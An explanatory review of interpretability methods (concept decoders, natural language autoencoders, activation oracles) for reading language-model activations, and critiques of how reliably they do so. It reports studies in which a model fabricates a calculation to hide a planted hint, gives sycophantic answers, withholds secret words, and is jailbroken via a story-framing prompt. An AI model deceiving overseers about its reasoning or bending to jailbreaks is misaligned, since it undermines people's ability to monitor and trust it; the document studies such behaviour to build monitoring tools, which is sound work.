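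The concepts have no meaning at the start of training. To give them one, Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three pieces of 16 tokens each. The target model reads the first two pieces, and the encoder compresses its activations over the second. The answering module then has to predict the third piece, whose tokens are $s_1, \dots, s_{16}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p(s_t \mid s_{<t},\, \tilde{h}_1, \dots, \tilde{h}_{16})$$

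The loss trains the encoder and the module together, so the encoder learns concepts that help the module predict. The first piece can help only through information that attention has carried from it into the second piece's activations.

The "predictive" objective is to predict what a human author wrote next, which may differ from how the target model would have continued the passage. Huang and colleagues also tried training the module to match the target model's own predictions, but this gave slightly worse results.

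During training, many concepts tended to drop out of the top 16 permanently, including nearly a third of them in a run on 72 million tokens. Adding a loss term that nudges unused concepts towards activations they almost match kept more than 90 per cent of concepts in use.

For the second stage, Huang and colleagues froze the encoder and fine-tuned the answering module on multiple-choice questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as their job or marital status. They kept only dialogues in which the model's answers to several questions were consistent with the attribute. The labels therefore reflect the model's behaviour as well as the prompt, so they are closer to its internal state than a label like "this review is positive". They trained the module on 78 attributes and tested it on two new ones, gender and age.

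Compression might have cost a great deal of accuracy here, and with little pretraining it did. But from 36 million tokens of pretraining onwards, the module did about as well on the new attributes as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations. A version whose encoder came from a sparse autoencoder did poorly. (A sparse autoencoder also reduces an activation to a few active concepts, but its training goal is to rebuild the activation from them.)

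More pretraining also made the concepts easier to interpret. To measure this, Huang and colleagues had one language model describe each concept from the passages that activated it most, then tested how well another model could predict from the description where the concept would be active. The prediction scores rose with more data and started to level off beyond about 100 million tokens. At the larger budgets, sparse autoencoders with 50 active concepts overtook the encoder. Huang and colleagues used the encoder trained on 72 million tokens for everything that follows.

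### Jailbreaks and secret hints

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. Huang and colleagues combined 50 harmful actions with three known jailbreaks and kept the combinations that worked on the target model. In one jailbreak, Dream, the user asks the model to complete a story in which a student dreams of a lesson on a harmful action, such as robbing a bank. The answering module received concepts from the prompt alone and answered a question such as "What is the assistant thinking about right now?" Another model, GPT-5-mini, counted the answer as showing awareness if it named the harmful action.

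On Dream, the module's awareness rate was 50 per cent, while every other method, including a LatentQA decoder and asking the target model directly, stayed below 30 per cent. The module's lead was not consistent across jailbreaks. On one that splits the action into three separate words, removing the bottleneck at test time more than tripled the score.

The Dream prompt contains the words "how to rob a bank". An answering module that recovered and repeated those words would be scored as aware, whether or not the target model would comply. Since every prompt in the test was a successful jailbreak, the score can't show whether the module distinguishes successful jailbreaks from failed ones. It measures how often the harmful topic gets through the bottleneck and into the answer, which is easier than predicting the model's behaviour.

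For the secret hints, Huang and colleagues asked the target model for each prime number from the 9,950th to the 9,999th and confirmed that it couldn't answer correctly. They then put the answer in the prompt, described it as a "top-secret shortcut", and told the model to pretend that it had worked the number out. The model now answered correctly, so it almost certainly used the hint. When asked whether it had taken any shortcuts, it tended to make up a clever calculation.

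The decoders revealed the hint far more often, over ten sampled answers per prime. The answering module did best with the bottleneck removed, and the LatentQA decoder did nearly as well. With the normal 16 concepts, the module performed poorly until pretraining reached 72 million tokens. The bottleneck therefore reduced accuracy on this task, but without it, readers can't trace the module's answers to a list of concepts.

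In this test, too, much of the answer is in the prompt. One sampled response from the module mentioned both the "top-secret shortcut" and the recommendation to pretend, in almost the same words as the prompt. The test included no hints that the model ignored, which would have shown whether the module was just copying the prompt. Huang and colleagues also tested the module on concepts they had inserted directly into the activations, so that it couldn't get the answer from a prompt. It named these concepts more often than the LatentQA decoder did.

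### What the bottleneck makes checkable

The bottleneck lets a person inspect everything the answering module received about the target model. For example, when Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety. Huang and colleagues asked the module whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of the answers mentioned legal liability. They then checked the active concepts and found that, in 48 of 50 refusals, one of the strongest had a description that included legal contexts and circumstances of responsibility.

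This agreement is some evidence because the concept descriptions come from a procedure separate from the module. But the same description begins with "tokens like '.'", so the concept may also respond to full stops. To connect it with refusals, one would need to know how often it is active when the model answers a harmless question. Other descriptions are equally imprecise. In one example where the model assumed the user was male, the relevant concepts were "Jeff" and "Luis".

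Their other example has better support. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the module what else the model was considering, its answers mentioned times and dates about 30 per cent of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90 per cent of cases. (As a date, 9/11 comes after 9/9.) The strongest of the three pieces of evidence comes from earlier work by Meng and colleagues, which did not rely on the decoder. They found that suppressing date-related neurons in the target model corrects the error.

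A researcher can check an activation oracle only by changing its inputs, such as by rephrasing the question, choosing different tokens or layers, or swapping in an activation from another prompt, and seeing whether the answer changes. The same checks work on a Predictive Concept Decoder, but the researcher can also compare its answer with its concept list. If the module answers "because of the expert" and no active concept relates to experts, authority or advice, the reason probably came from the module rather than the activations. The researcher could also delete a concept from the list and ask again.

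The list has 16 entries per token, so a 40-token message can produce up to 640 entries. Even a perfect match between the answer and the concepts would not show that the target model used them.

### From known answers to unknown ones

Both systems learn from a large amount of unlabelled text, but they learn to answer questions by training on examples with labelled answers. Researchers can only label what they can already find out, such as the instruction they gave a model, the sentiment of a review, or an assumption about the user that shows up consistently in the model's replies. They seldom have labels for questions such as whether a model answered (C) because of an expert.

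Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did well on seven classification datasets held out from training. But anyone can answer the questions in them by reading the text (whether a headline is about China, for instance), so the datasets don't test whether the oracles can identify something like a hidden motive. Barez and colleagues list generalisation among the open technical problems of LatentQA.

Fine-tuned models partly solve this problem, because researchers train the secret into the model and so know the correct answer. But fine-tuning has usually changed such a model in only one or two ways, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that training a commercial model changes it in many more.

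## How can activations be put into words without labelled answers?

Nobody has labels for why a model gave a particular answer, so a natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses the saved activation itself as the training target. One language model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into a short text. Another, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that text alone. Training rewards texts that bring the prediction close to the original activation.

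Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that nobody can check an explanation of an activation directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes. The researchers therefore count an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a restricted code and then rebuilds the input from it. The code is usually a list of numbers, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses English.

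### From a vector to text and back

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. For the planet question, a researcher would save the activation $h$ at the last token of the prompt, from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets describing a vector and contains a placeholder token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the placeholder's initial vector with the saved activation and let the verbalizer write. (An activation oracle receives its activations slightly later, after its second layer.)

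The researchers first rescale the activation to a fixed length. In open-weight models, the length that works is much greater than an ordinary token vector's. They suspect, but haven't studied closely, that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged and reaches the layers that can interpret it.

The verbalizer describes an activation without being asked a question about it. In the planet case, its output might be (this example is invented): "Astronomy quiz with lettered options. An expert's recommendation precedes the question. The final token calls for a single letter, probably (C)."

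The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads the explanation inside a second fixed prompt, and its own activation $h'$ at the last token becomes the raw material for the reconstruction:

$$\hat{h} = M h' + c$$

Training sets the map's matrix $M$ and vector $c$. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains why the map is necessary. The vector $h'$ comes from a model reading a description, while $h$ comes from a model reading the quiz itself. The two kinds of vector lie in different regions of the same space, and the map carries one region onto the other.

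### Scoring the reconstruction

Write $\mathrm{AV}$ for the verbalizer and $\mathrm{AR}$ for the reconstructor. The loss is the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, over many activations $h$ and over the explanations $z$ that the verbalizer might write for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

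Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 before computing this, so the explanation only has to convey a direction.

A raw distance is hard to interpret, because a small error may just mean that the activations are all alike. They therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error of a system that ignores its input and always outputs the mean activation $\bar{h}$:

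$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\left[\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2\right]}$$

Suppose there are two activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their mean is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and each is at a squared distance of $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ from it. The reconstructor returns $(0.8, 0.2)$ for the first and $(0.4, 0.6)$ for the second. The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.32, which average 0.2, so the FVE is $1 - 0.2/0.5 = 0.6$. Scored separately, the first activation would get 0.84 and the second 0.36. An FVE of 0.6 can therefore be an average over some activations that the text describes well and others that it hardly describes.

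FVE also compares vectors without checking whether the text is true, as Šekrst and Geld point out, so a false sentence gets full credit if it helps the reconstructor.

### The warm start

The loss doesn't require $z$ to be readable or even related to the content of $h$. The first obstacle, though, was that the verbalizer wrote nonsense when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model, because it had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

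They now begin with a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points, save the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that token. Then they fine-tune the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This stage alone usually brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4. At this point the verbalizer has only learned to imitate summaries, so a decent description of the passage seems enough to recover about a third of the variance.

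Opus 4.5 was instructed to list the four or five features a language model would find most useful for predicting the next token, and to say what the model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text stops. One sample passage, on Korean history, breaks off inside a name, at "Annals of the Jos". Opus 4.5 wrote that the name must be completed before anything else can follow.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this prompt "leads the witness". Opus 4.5 sees only the text, not the activation, so its summary is a guess about what another model would be thinking. The verbalizer learns the style of these summaries and keeps it through the rest of training. If an explanation later reads "expects the letter (C)", the letter may come from the activation while the word "expects" comes from the warm start. The reconstruction score would not correct this, because it has little effect on wording that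 doesn't change the rebuilt vector.

Lin and Chanin (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that the NLAs on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring model internals, produce three paragraphs, the last of which is about the token itself. This layout probably also comes from the warm-start prompt, which requires the final feature to describe the very end of the text.

To limit the bias, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used mostly web-style text and few chats for the warm start, because web-style text contains no assistant whose motives Opus 4.5 could speculate about. They did not carefully study how much bias remains.

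### Training the two models together

After the warm start, the two models train together. Each step has three parts:

1. The verbalizer writes several explanations for each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression, with the explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets.
3. The verbalizer takes one step of reinforcement learning, in which explanations with a smaller reconstruction error earn a higher reward.

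The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it affects the loss only through the words it samples. Training can use the derivative of the error to adjust the reconstructor's weights, but the derivative can't pass back through a choice between "expert" and "teacher". Instead, the verbalizer samples several texts, and those with lower errors get higher rewards. Suppose it writes three explanations for the planet activation, with errors of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. GRPO, the algorithm Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for open-weight models, compares each reward with the others in the group and makes the first text more likely and the third less likely. If only the first mentioned the expert, the verbalizer will tend to mention such people more often.

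The reward is the negative logarithm of the error, minus a penalty,

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathrm{AV} \,\|\, \mathrm{AV}_{\mathrm{start}}\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that change is penalized. Gibberish that the reconstructor could decode would be very improbable under the warm-started verbalizer, so the penalty would be large. The penalty keeps the text fluent, but it also preserves patterns the verbalizer learned from Opus 4.5. Writing quality still declines steadily during training. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training but gave noticeably better writing at the same FVE.

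The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reach an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. The reconstruction misses the remaining 20 to 40 per cent of the variance, either because the explanation omits the information or because the reconstructor cannot recover it from the explanation.

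Others have obtained similar figures. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, published by ceselder on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that FVE rose from 53 per cent at the start of reinforcement learning to about 78 per cent after 800 steps. Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method. According to Denamganaï, Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as proof that the round trip worked, without concluding that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same activations more accurately than the decoder did.

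### Russian answers to English questions

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over one such transcript. The explanations described the user as really a native Russian speaker early in the prompt, before its one obvious cue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

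They then took five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the explanations named each language. In all five, the explanations kept naming the language of the coming reply long before the model used it. Other foreign languages rarely appeared, so the verbalizer was not just prone to mentioning foreign languages. But all five transcripts ended in a switch, so the count doesn't show how often explanations name a foreign language when the model goes on to reply in English.

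Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the fine-tuning data because the language appeared so early and persistently. They thought someone might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of where an English prompt came from. The researchers later found training data that fit this description.

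This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the hypothesis concerned files the verbalizer had no access to, and the search could have found nothing. It confirms where the behaviour came from, but not every part of the explanations. The faulty data would teach a model to anticipate a Russian reply, and an activation that encodes "the reply will be in Russian" could produce much the same text as one that encodes "this user is Russian". A sceptic might add that an engineer who saw a Russian answer to an English question would suspect mismatched data without any decoder.

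Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a question-based method would probably have missed the early signs, because nobody would have thought to ask about the user's native language. If someone had asked an activation oracle whether the model had inferred that the user was Russian, the question itself would have suggested the answer. An NLA receives no such hint, so a specific and unexpected word in its output is stronger evidence.

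### Five tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five evaluations to measure whether explanations generally become more informative as the FVE rises, since a few successful cases don't show this. The evaluations use facts that the researchers expected the activation to encode. One is a set of classification questions. In another, the target model sees about 30 multiple-choice questions with one option marked in each. The marked options are either all right or all wrong, and a grader checks whether the explanation is correct about which. A third concerns the assistant's reason for its answer, such as ethical concern.

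Scores on all five evaluations improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. The Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83 to 86 per cent on classification, so it had nearly all of its ability on that task before reinforcement learning began. It also had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five evaluations. A higher FVE therefore doesn't mean a more informative NLA when the target models differ.

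Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full text would probably score high on all of these tasks. They use the evaluations only to compare NLAs, especially those from different stages of the same training run. A good score therefore shows only that the explanation contains facts from the prompt.

They also tested whether the training teaches a general skill. They took Opus 4.6 verbalizers from several stages of training and fine-tuned them to answer questions, using Pan and colleagues' dataset. All of them did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 fine-tuned directly on that data. But more reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and the verbalizer taken right after the warm start sometimes beat the later ones. Pretraining on context prediction, the simpler task from Karvonen and colleagues' training mixture, often worked about as well and took less compute. These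 results do not yet show that the reconstruction stage is worth the extra compute for question answering.

### What an explanation costs

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it decodes. Decoding a single layer across a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to decode longer transcripts in full. Audits often involve longer transcripts, so researchers have to choose which tokens to decode. A linear probe, by contrast, needs little enough compute to run on every token.

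Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, the reinforcement learning stage raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 GPU-hours, excluding the warm start. By comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model in about 90 GPU-hours.

Researchers don't always have to train a new NLA for each new version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained on the original model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the same impression but did not test it carefully. Anyone can run the NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B on Neuronpedia.

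### More layers, earlier tokens and longer windows

A standard NLA decodes one layer at one token, so it may miss important computation at other layers or tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried three ways to widen the input. They used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 36 layers, and their baseline was a standard NLA that decodes layer 24. Their explanations were at most 150 tokens long.

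The multilayer version receives 28 activations from the same token, one from each of layers 8 to 35, but still has to rebuild only the one from layer 24. Rebuilding several layers brought no clear benefit. The idea came from testing the baseline on models that had learned to withhold a secret word. For some of these models, the baseline recovered the word more often from an early layer than from layer 24, though it was trained only on layer 24. The multilayer version was better than the baseline at finding the secret words and about as good or better at everything else. It also detected more of the concepts that Bazzani and Mossing had injected at layer 12, but this proves little because its input now included layer 12.

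The second variant takes the multilayer input and adds a summary of everything before the current token $t$. A small attention layer compares the current activation with each earlier one, turns the similarities into weights $a_s$ that add up to 1, and takes a weighted sum:

$$c_t = \sum_{s<t} a_s\, W_V\, h(s), \qquad a_s \propto \exp\left(\tau \cos\left(h(t),\, W_K h(s)\right)\right)$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_K$ and the number $\tau$ are learned along with the verbalizer. The NLA with the pooled vector did better than the multilayer version at guessing the period in which a book was written, and about the same on the other evaluations.

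Bazzani and Mossing also tried giving the verbalizer the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. Its longest verbatim quotations from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. They then trained a separate reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-token NLA, so copying the nearby words would be enough to get most of the NLA's score.

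The third variant, multiscale training, addresses the cost of long transcripts. The verbalizer receives the average activation over a window of $w$ tokens, with each activation first scaled to length 1:

$$\bar{h}^{(w)}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} \frac{h_\ell(t-i)}{\lVert h_\ell(t-i)\rVert}$$

Averaging activations over windows of 64 tokens reduces the number of explanations needed for a 10,000-token transcript from 10,000 to 157. Averaging preserves what the model represents throughout the window but weakens anything it represents at only one token. Secret words appeared mostly at the token that opens the assistant's turn, and they became harder to recover as the window grew. Signs that the model had made up a fact were spread across the invented passage, and they became easier to detect as the window grew, until it was longer than the passage. At large window sizes, an NLA trained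 on a mix of single tokens and windows of up to 256 tokens recovered more secret words and injected concepts than the multilayer version did.

The best overall recipe tested combines activations from several layers, pooled activations from earlier tokens, and a brief final training phase that rewards true claims about the text. It beat the baseline on most evaluations.

Some of those evaluations are harder than the original five. Bazzani and Mossing chose attributes that Qwen3-8B reports poorly when asked: a blogger's age, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. They had Qwen3-8B guess each attribute, once from the text and once from NLA explanations of a few activations in that text. It guessed better from the explanations with almost all of the 32 wordings they tried. That seems to answer the worry about a reader with the full text, but only for a reader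 as weak as Qwen3-8B, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. As with activation oracles, the verbalizer may also have worked out some of the answers itself.

Another evaluation resembles the planet question. The target model, Qwen3-8B, sees 30 questions in which a black square marks the right option, then one in which the square marks a wrong option. Bazzani and Mossing collected cases in which the model got the last question wrong, and repeated that question without the mark to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then had to tell from the NLA's explanation which errors the mark had caused. This requires information about what the model would have answered without the mark, whereas the original test with marked options concerned only a fact about the prompt. Scores improved during the first 100 training steps and stayed flat for the remaining 400, and the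 wider inputs did not raise them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information of this kind.

On two other evaluations, scores rose early in training and then fell, even while the reconstructions kept improving. One evaluation concerned the period of a book, and the other checked whether the explanation mentions a plausible method, such as a particular theorem, for a mathematics problem the model answered without writing out any steps. Bazzani and Mossing think the training may be crowding this information out. The explanation is short and only has to help rebuild layer 24, so a phrase from the prompt can replace a remark about the method if the phrase helps more.

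## Is the decoder reading the activation or something else?

An activation oracle that outputs "(C), because of the expert" may have recovered and paraphrased the expert's sentence (text inversion), drawn on its own weights, or taken its answer from the wording of the question. Researchers can test for each of these by constructing cases in which relying on it would produce the wrong answer.

### Recovering the text from the activation

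*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* compared two verbalizers with a reader that received no activations. The verbalizers were Patchscopes and a decoder trained with Pan and colleagues' LatentQA method. The task was to complete facts about a subject in the target model's input, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The text-only reader was the same language model, given the input and the question as an ordinary prompt.

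On Llama-3.1-8B, the LatentQA decoder and the text-only reader both averaged 64 per cent over six kinds of fact, and Patchscopes averaged 38. On Ministral-8B, the text-only reader averaged 68 per cent, the LatentQA decoder 61 and Patchscopes 27. These results don't show whether the decoders copy text, because the benchmark can't distinguish a decoder that does from one that doesn't.

The researchers then tested whether the activations contain enough of the input text to copy. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct an input from its activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama. It averaged 64 per cent correct answers, the same as the LatentQA decoder, so reconstructing the text would be enough to match that decoder's score. A single activation contains less of the text, but reconstructions from one still gave about 30 per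 cent correct answers. Patchscopes got about 10 per cent when also limited to a single layer.

In most of its training examples, an activation oracle has to recover the words around an activation. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) gives the example of an oracle that reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic when the model has just written the words "modular arithmetic". The oracle may have recovered only those words from the activation, and no information about uncertainty.

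### Tasks that the nearby text can't solve

In a critique published on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, Jakkli and colleagues tested the public oracles for Qwen3 on three tasks in which recovering the nearby text would not help. The oracles performed at or near chance on all three. A version for the machine learning conference ICML is titled *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026).

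In one task, the target model had to solve arithmetic problems without a chain of thought, and the oracle had to name the answer before the model had written any of it. On four problems with answers ranging from −8369 to 2408, the oracle output "the number 10" every time. When asked a different question, it gave 12 for two of them and 123456789 for another. It gave the same numbers even for 1 + 1. Jakkli and colleagues note that the correct number may still have ranked high among the oracle's less likely outputs, but they did not test this rigorously.

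Another task concerned sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer a user seems to want. The researchers found about 200 questions on which a hint about the user's preference reliably changed Qwen3-32B's answer from A to B. They tested ten prompts with the hint and ten without. The model's chain of thought defended B without mentioning the user. Given activations from the whole reply, the oracle distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.60 (the post's own summary gives 0.55). A trained probe reached 0.77 on the same activations, but the researchers scored it on its training examples, so that figure is probably too high. With only ten cases in each group, 0.60 is compatible with both chance and a fairly useful detector.

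The third task used 25 pairs of problems. One problem in a pair might give a swimming pool's length and width, while the other gave only its floor area. Jakkli and colleagues collected 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information:

| Problem | Words at the decoded tokens | Oracle reports missing information |
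|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete problem | 57% |

The first and last rows have identical words but different activations, and the oracle gave the same verdict for 53 of the 54 phrases, so the higher rate in the middle row seems to come from the words. The oracle also never identified what was missing, although the post's summary counts one success. However, the activations for a neutral phrase may contain little information about a gap in the problem. Fitting a probe to these activations would help show whether they do.

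Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that accuracy can make an oracle look worse than it is. Oracles based on Qwen often default to "No" whatever the question. On the paper's sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83, because it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases than in the others, even when it still answered "No". The default to "No" can't by itself explain the critique's score of 0.60, which was already an AUROC. The two tests drew on the same dataset but differed in other ways, so neither result refutes the other.

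### Changing the mistake but not the words

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and then revise what they have just written. Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 cases in which the reason was not obvious from the preceding text, and asked the oracle what the model was unsure about. About 10 per cent of the answers were correct and specific. This fell to about 5 per cent after they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone.

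They then took cases that the oracle had got right and edited the earlier reasoning to contain a different mistake. The words at the decoded tokens stayed the same, so an oracle using the activations should have changed its answer. In 15 edited cases, the oracle gave its old answer five times, switched to a wrong answer twice and switched to the right one eight times. All eight correct answers repeated a keyword from just before the decoded tokens.

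In one of these cases, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. It originally used the identity $(a-b)(a+b) = a^2 - b^2$, and the oracle's output mentioned algebraic identities. In the edited version, the model checked only the last digit, and the oracle's output reported doubt about the other digits. The words "units digit" came immediately before the tokens whose activations the oracle received.

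The eight updated answers are good evidence that the oracle used the activations, because nothing else in its input had changed. But the oracle may have recovered only the nearby words that attention had carried forward. A stricter test would edit an early step and leave the last few sentences unchanged. Bauer and colleagues' benchmark includes a related test that uses identical tokens from different contexts, and they report that their improved oracles did substantially better on it. That test checks whether the answers differ meaningfully, which is easier than answering correctly.

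Part of the improvement came from training data designed to discourage text inversion. Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer the question using activations from the first part. Replacing the old question-answer data with these examples raised the overall benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale where 0 is chance.

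### Knowledge that belongs to the verbalizer

A verbalizer that can't recover the answer from the text may still have learned it in training. To separate what the verbalizer learned from what the target model learned, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* trained target models on biographies of invented people, each with attributes such as a country and a favourite food. The biographies came in three versions: one with attributes that suited the names, one with those attributes shuffled among the people, and one with made-up names and attributes.

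The LatentQA decoder named the right country 72 per cent of the time in the first version, 3 per cent in the shuffled one and never in the made-up one. The target models had learned from all three, so the accuracy of a decoder that reported their knowledge should not have fallen this much. A decoder that guessed the country from the sound of a name would produce this pattern. In the shuffled version, the LatentQA decoder's answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target model had learned.

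The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, teaching the made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target model. The target model's activations could not contain these facts, but the LatentQA decoder still averaged 27 per cent over the six attributes. It averaged 24 per cent when both models had learned such facts, so the target model's knowledge made no visible difference. Some of these correct answers may be luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values in the data, and a verbalizer that had learned only the list of values would guess correctly at least a tenth of the time.

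Karvonen and colleagues did better on their own shuffled version, where their oracles scored clearly above zero. The maximum possible score may also be low, since a linear probe averaged only 25 per cent on the version of the earlier dataset that was large enough to fit one. Karvonen and colleagues also found that their target models answered most open questions correctly but fell to near chance on the same questions in yes/no form. The activations may not contain the facts in an easily usable form.

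On censored topics, it is hard to tell whether an oracle is reading the activations or using what it learned in training. Qwen3 has learned facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but it gives false answers about them or refuses to discuss them. An oracle for Qwen3 is a fine-tuned Qwen3, so it has learned the same facts. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle whether the model was hiding something. Over three topics, it detected the censorship in 5 of 9 answers with the activations and in 7 of 9 without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that was given the transcript detected it in 5 of 9. Training a model as an oracle seems to weaken its censorship, which would explain why it could answer without any activations. Nine answers are too few to rank the methods, but the oracle did no better with the activations than without them, so these results are not evidence that it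 relied on them.

### Questions that contain the answer

Asking whether a model is hiding information about organ harvesting names the topic and suggests a "yes". Researchers still use such leading questions because open ones often fail. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) measured the difference between the two on Qwen3-8B, using a puzzle about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be at the car wash, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs.

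Jo gave an activation oracle the activations from the part of the reply that contained this recommendation, and changed only the question:

| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

An oracle's failure may therefore be due to the question. But an oracle asked to choose between two options will pick one even if the activations contain nothing relevant. Given activations from unrelated prompts, such as ones about philosophy or recipes, the oracle chose "drive" in 19 of 23 clear answers. It chose "walk" in 15 of 22 runs on activations from just before the recommendation, which is informative because its default is "drive".

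Jo also checked whether the oracle was just recovering text from the activations (text inversion). The oracle answered "walk" in only 2 of 8 cases where the decoded tokens included that word, but in 64 of 102 where they didn't. Words further away did affect the answer. When "walk" but not the other option occurred within 25 tokens, the oracle answered "walk" in 12 of 13 cases. However, most passages mentioned both options, and the oracle still mostly answered "walk" for those, so Jo concludes that text recovery can't explain the results.

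The oracle's own knowledge might explain its answers. Six of the 22 runs ended with the model recommending driving, and the oracle had answered "walk" in five of them. Jo suggests that the model leaned towards walking before it switched to driving. But the oracle is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, which usually gets the puzzle wrong. If the activations conveyed only the puzzle, the oracle could have attempted it and wrongly answered "walk" itself. Unrelated prompts can't rule this out because they don't contain the puzzle. A better baseline would be another copy of Qwen3-8B that reads the transcript up to the same point and answers the same question.

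Other researchers guard against wording effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or deployment" and then reversing the words, in case the oracle favours the last option. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two wordings for each secret-keeping task, chose the better one on separate validation prompts and reported its score. Bauer and colleagues found that AUROC changes much less with the wording than accuracy does.

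### Where the activations do add something

Jakkli and colleagues found that the oracles did better than a text-only reader on some tasks. In one, they steered the model by adding a weak "pirate" vector to its activations. The model's reply barely changed, and a language model that read it detected nothing unusual. The oracle nevertheless described the model as contemplating "the mysteries of the sea". Neither the text nor the question mentioned pirates, so the information must have come from the activations. The test shows only that an oracle can detect a concept researchers have added. A concept the model has computed itself may be harder to detect.

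The oracle also chose the right reason for a change of mind from four options 66 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a reader that saw only the words at the decoded tokens. With 15 questions, that is a difference of about three correct answers. The oracle was also better than such a reader at predicting the next tokens in a chain of thought and much better at recovering the previous ones, which is the skill that text inversion requires.

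Giving the oracle more activations can also help. On a backtracking task with Qwen3-8B, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the final activation and 2.10 from the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score from reading the full text, but only the oracle had trained on questions about a model's state. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues gave a model the same training with text in place of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They do not consider this strong evidence, but the comparison is important to repeat, because if the result held up, oracles would have no advantage over text for monitoring a model.

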